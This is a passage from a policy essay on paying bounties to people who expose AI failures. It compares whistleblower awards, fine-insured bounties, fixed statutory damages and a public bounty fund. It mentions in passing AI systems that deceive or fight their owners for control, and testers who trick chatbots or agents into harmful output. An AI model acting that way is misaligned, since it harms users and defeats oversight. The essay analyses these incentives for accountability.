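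A warehouse manager in Singapore might notice that a customer is sending $100 million of restricted chips on to China. He could report this anonymously, though he would have to swear to the information under penalty of perjury and identify himself before collecting an award. The department would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would update him at least every 90 days (the sponsors' announcement says 30). Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the transaction's value, or $200 million here, so his award could be $20 million to $60 million.

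He probably has less to lose than an AI researcher. If speaking up cost him $600,000, he would break even at a fine of $40 million, assuming the same 5% chance and 30% share. The main difficulty is probably collecting the fine, because a smuggler can trade through a shell company with no money. The bill also lists seized property among the results the programme should reward, but it bases the award only on fines. If the government confiscated the chips and never collected a fine, he might get nothing.

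An informant would also depend on the Commerce Department's willingness to act. Lau and colleagues recount a *New York Times* investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling. Commerce agents had been investigating for months when lawyers for Nvidia, which made the chips, contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The blacklisting may hurt the company, but it raises no money for an informant to share.

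The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, where wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as "held at the desk". A House committee had already approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us. Neither is among the chip bills that Lau and colleagues say could be included in the annual defence bill, though their list may be incomplete. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the Senate bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

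The votes suggest that politicians of both parties accept paying informants when national security is at stake. But the programme would pay for information about where chips go, not for showing that a model trained on them is dangerous.

### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a more radical system on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In posts such as *Who Vouches For You?*, he suggests that everyone should have a private insurer, or "voucher", that promises to pay the fine if a court convicts them of a crime. Private bounty hunters would look for crimes and collect a bounty for each one they proved in court. The insurer would have a strong incentive to keep its customers from committing crimes, and could offer lower premiums to those who agreed to closer monitoring.

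Gary Becker and George Stigler had already suggested in 1974 that private enforcers could keep the fines of the offenders they catch. William Landes and Richard Posner objected a year later that this could produce too much enforcement. A high fine normally lets the state deter crime while catching few offenders, but if enforcers keep the money, a high fine attracts more enforcers. Legislators can avoid this by setting the bounty separately from the fine. Many offenders also cannot pay their fines, a problem Hanson addresses by adding compulsory insurance.

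Hanson applied the insurance idea to AI in *Foom Liability* (2023). ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that people lose control of it.) He proposed that developers insure themselves against damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deception, and a system fighting its owners for control. If the harm is $10 million, M is also $10 million, F is 2 and three signs are present, the developer owes $20 million times eight, or $160 million.

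This formula makes developers pay more for the kinds of failure that could lead to a catastrophe. But it applies only after somebody has been harmed, and it pays nothing to a person who finds the fault before then. A fine-insured bounty would pay that person for the discovery.

For the insulin advice, a legislature could set a $20 million fine for releasing a chatbot that gives life-threatening medical advice in more than one in 1,000 conversations on a given subject, and a $5 million bounty for exposing the fault. No developer could release a chatbot to the public without an insurer that guarantees the fine. Anyone could test the chatbot, and the first person to prove the fault to a court would collect the bounty from the insurer. The rest of the fine would go to the state.

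If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of such a fine in a year, it must charge at least $2 million. If the developer lets the insurer test the chatbot before release and fixes what it finds, the chance might fall to 2% and the premium to $400,000. The developer then has a reason to spend up to $1.6 million a year on safety even if no bounty hunter ever appears.

To set the price, insurers have to estimate these chances, and they have little experience with AI. In 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. If insurance were compulsory and only a few firms offered it, those firms would in practice decide who could release a model. No insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions, so the system has to impose fines for faults that people find before one happens.

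#### Blackmail and false accusation

If exposing a failure would bring the company a $20 million fine and the finder a $5 million bounty, the finder could offer to keep quiet for $10 million. He would get twice the bounty, and the company would save half the fine. Any payment between $5 million and $20 million would leave both better off.

Hanson has argued for years that blackmail should be legal, because the fear of having to pay a blackmailer discourages wrongdoing much as a fine does. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because it keeps giving the advice after its developer has paid for silence. The developer would have some reason to fix the chatbot, since someone else could find the problem and demand money too. But if only one employee has access to the evidence, the company might pay her once and leave the chatbot as it is.

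If the bounty equalled the fine, the company and the person who found the failure would have nothing to gain from a secret deal, except that the company might still pay to avoid bad publicity. A bounty that large would also bring back the excessive enforcement that worried Landes and Posner. It seems better to make any payment for silence a separate offence with its own bounty, because the company would then have to trust everyone who knew about the deal not to report it.

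False accusations are easier to discourage. A court could require the accuser to deposit $50,000, which would go to the developer if the accusation failed. With a $5 million bounty, an accusation would then be profitable on average only if it had at least about a 1% chance of succeeding. That would stop people from filing thousands of guesses. An accuser with strong evidence but little money could ask a law firm to put up the deposit in exchange for part of the bounty.

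### Fixed damages under Illinois's biometric law

Some laws already make companies pay a fixed sum for a violation, whether or not it caused measurable harm. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids companies from collecting a person's fingerprint or face scan without written consent. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal costs.

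In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people whose rights under the state's biometric privacy law are violated can sue without proving any further injury. In that case, the theme-park company Six Flags had scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass. Such a rule removes the main obstacle to suing over many AI failures, because nobody has to wait for an accident or put a dollar value on the harm.

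Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a claim that its software had recognised faces in users' photographs without consent. About 1.6 million people claimed a share. The lawyers received $97.5 million, and three users received $5,000 each for serving as named plaintiffs.

Damages under such a law can become excessive. In 2023 the state's highest court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan of an employee's finger counted as a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for up to 9,500 employees. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person can recover only once for the same kind of collection. At $1,000 each, 9,500 employees would receive a total of $9.5 million.

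Even fixed damages are worth only what the defendant can pay. Clearview AI built a face-recognition system from billions of photographs on the internet, and people sued it under the Illinois law and other laws. Because Clearview could not afford a large cash settlement, the deal a judge approved in March 2025 gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time.

A similar law could give $1,000 to every user who received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. If a million people asked about insulin and 2% received dangerous advice, the developer would owe $20 million. But the researcher who discovered the fault could claim only $1,000, or nothing if she had tested the chatbot on someone else's account. Lawyers would have the strongest incentive to look for failures, since they could combine 20,000 small claims and charge a fee on the total.

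California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, lets people who sue in the public interest keep 25% of the civil penalty. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, and anyone may sue over a violation, even if they weren't exposed. A 25% share of a $20 million penalty for the insulin advice would be $5 million. The person suing must first give 60 days' notice to the business and to public prosecutors, who can take over the case, and a lawyer must certify that a qualified expert has reviewed the evidence.

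Critics complain that a small group of law firms uses Proposition 65 to extract settlements from businesses over trivial exposures, and that most of the money goes to legal fees. This concern applies to some extent to AI too, because every chatbot makes mistakes, and a law that did not carefully define the dangerous ones would let lawyers sue every developer indefinitely.

### A bounty fund outside the company

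The second route for outsiders is a fund that would pay them for finding failures in AI systems. Taxpayers, donors or the industry would finance it, and its staff, rather than a court, would decide which findings deserved a payment.

Rewards for exposing AI failures have a precedent in software security. In 2013, Microsoft and Facebook sponsored the Internet Bug Bounty to reward people who found flaws in widely used free software, whose developers often had no money for bounties. It paid Neel Mehta, a Google engineer, $15,000 for finding Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and other secrets on a large share of the world's secure websites. The European Commission paid for bounties on free software in 2019.

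AI companies have money for bounties, but they decide which findings to reward. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that many vendors have no clearly defined channel for reports and that others accept only narrow kinds of security flaw. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) compares programmes that pay outsiders to find bias, using design choices that Kenway and his co-authors had listed, such as whether a bounty is permanent and how wide its scope is. A public fund could set up a permanent programme with a wide scope, which few companies have done.

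A levy of 0.05% on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $50 million a year. If the fund spent three hours on each of 20,000 reports, at $100 an hour, sorting them would cost $6 million. If 5% of the reports were genuine, roughly the proportion that led curl to close its bounty, there would be 1,000 findings to reward. The remaining $44 million would pay an average of $44,000 for each, more than Anthropic's maximum for a universal jailbreak.

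The fund could pay for a report of the insulin advice without asking whether the advice broke any law. Its staff would ask the chatbot the question 500 times and expect to see the dangerous answer about ten times. They could then base the payment on how common and harmful the fault was.

If the fund depended on voluntary contributions, companies embarrassed by its findings could withdraw their money or press for a narrower scope. A statutory levy and a board without developers on it would reduce that risk. The fund could not force a developer to fix anything, but it could publish its findings after a deadline or pass them to a regulator. Researchers would still need legal protection from the companies whose models they tested.

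### How the proposals meet the four conditions

| Proposal | Source of money | Trigger | Checkable evidence | Entitled claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI whistleblower office | Sanctions | Only if an AI rule exists | Yes, by investigators | Yes, mostly insiders |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Fines | Export violations only | Yes, by investigators | Yes, most individuals |
| Fine-insured bounties | Developer's insurer | A listed failure | Yes, in court | The first to prove it |
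| Fixed damages, as in Illinois | Developer, if solvent | A listed violation | Often needs company records | People affected, not finders |
| Public or industry fund | Levy or donations | The fund accepts the finding | Yes, by repeating the test | Anyone its rules admit |

Of the proposed rewards, only fine-insured bounties and an outside fund could pay a finder for a dangerous fault before it harmed anyone or broke an existing law. Both are untested for AI failures in general. The fund is much easier to start, because one donor could finance a small version without new legislation. Fine-insured bounties need a law making the insurance compulsory, insurers willing to offer it, and courts that can judge how a model behaves.

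### False reports, leaked secrets and staged failures

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. Companies would gain little from obeying the rules if innocent ones often had to pay, but they have the same reason to obey as before if investigators reject nearly all the false tips. This argument is right about the companies but overlooks the work of rejecting the tips. The chip bill would let officials bar anyone who had sent several reports that were not credible. An outside fund could take a $100 deposit with each report and return it if the report was honest. A doctor with a single finding would risk $100, while someone sending 1,000 machine-written guesses would have to deposit $100,000.

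An accurate report can also look false if the company quietly changes the model before anyone checks. The fund would have to repeat the test as soon as a report arrived and keep a dated record of the model's answers.

Rewards could encourage employees to copy secrets they do not need to disclose. The usual answer is to pay only for confidential reports to an authority, and nothing to anyone who also gives the material to a competitor or publishes it without permission. The employee with the insulin results could limit the risk further by sending the fund her questions instead of the company's internal files, since the fund's staff could put the same questions to the public chatbot. This would not work for an unreleased model.

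The chip bill denies awards for information obtained by committing a crime, but its exceptions apply to that rule as well as to the one for auditors. As written, the bill could still allow an award to an informant who stole documents if he reasonably believed that reporting them was necessary to prevent significant financial harm.

People might also create failures to collect the reward. Beri and Baker would keep every award smaller than the sanction, so that a company and an informant who staged a violation together would lose money. A fund lacks this protection because a developer would pay the same levy whether or not a fault was reported. The developer could plant a fault, have a friend report it and split the $44,000. The fund could prevent this by charging the developer more than the bounty for each serious finding, which would also give the developer another reason to fix faults before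 release.

An employee might plant a fault without telling the company. Any scheme should refuse to pay people who helped cause the failure they report, and the developer's records of who changed what would often identify them. These records are less helpful when the fault came from training data that hundreds of people handled.

An outsider can provoke a failure with far less effort by asking a chatbot the same question in 10,000 strange ways until it says something terrible. Whether that deserves a reward depends on the danger. One reliable way to get help with a biological weapon may be enough, because a criminal would look for it too. For medical advice, the tester should have to use questions that patients plausibly ask and report every answer, including the harmless ones. If a law paid $1,000 for each bad answer, a tester who got 20 of them in 1,000 test conversations would earn $20,000.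 Illinois's limit of one recovery per person would cut that to $1,000.

Bounties for exposing failures in AI agents need a stricter rule and should cover only tests on systems that the tester owns or has permission to attack. Somebody who tricks an agent into breaking into a real company has proved that the agent is dangerous, but has also helped to cause the break-in.
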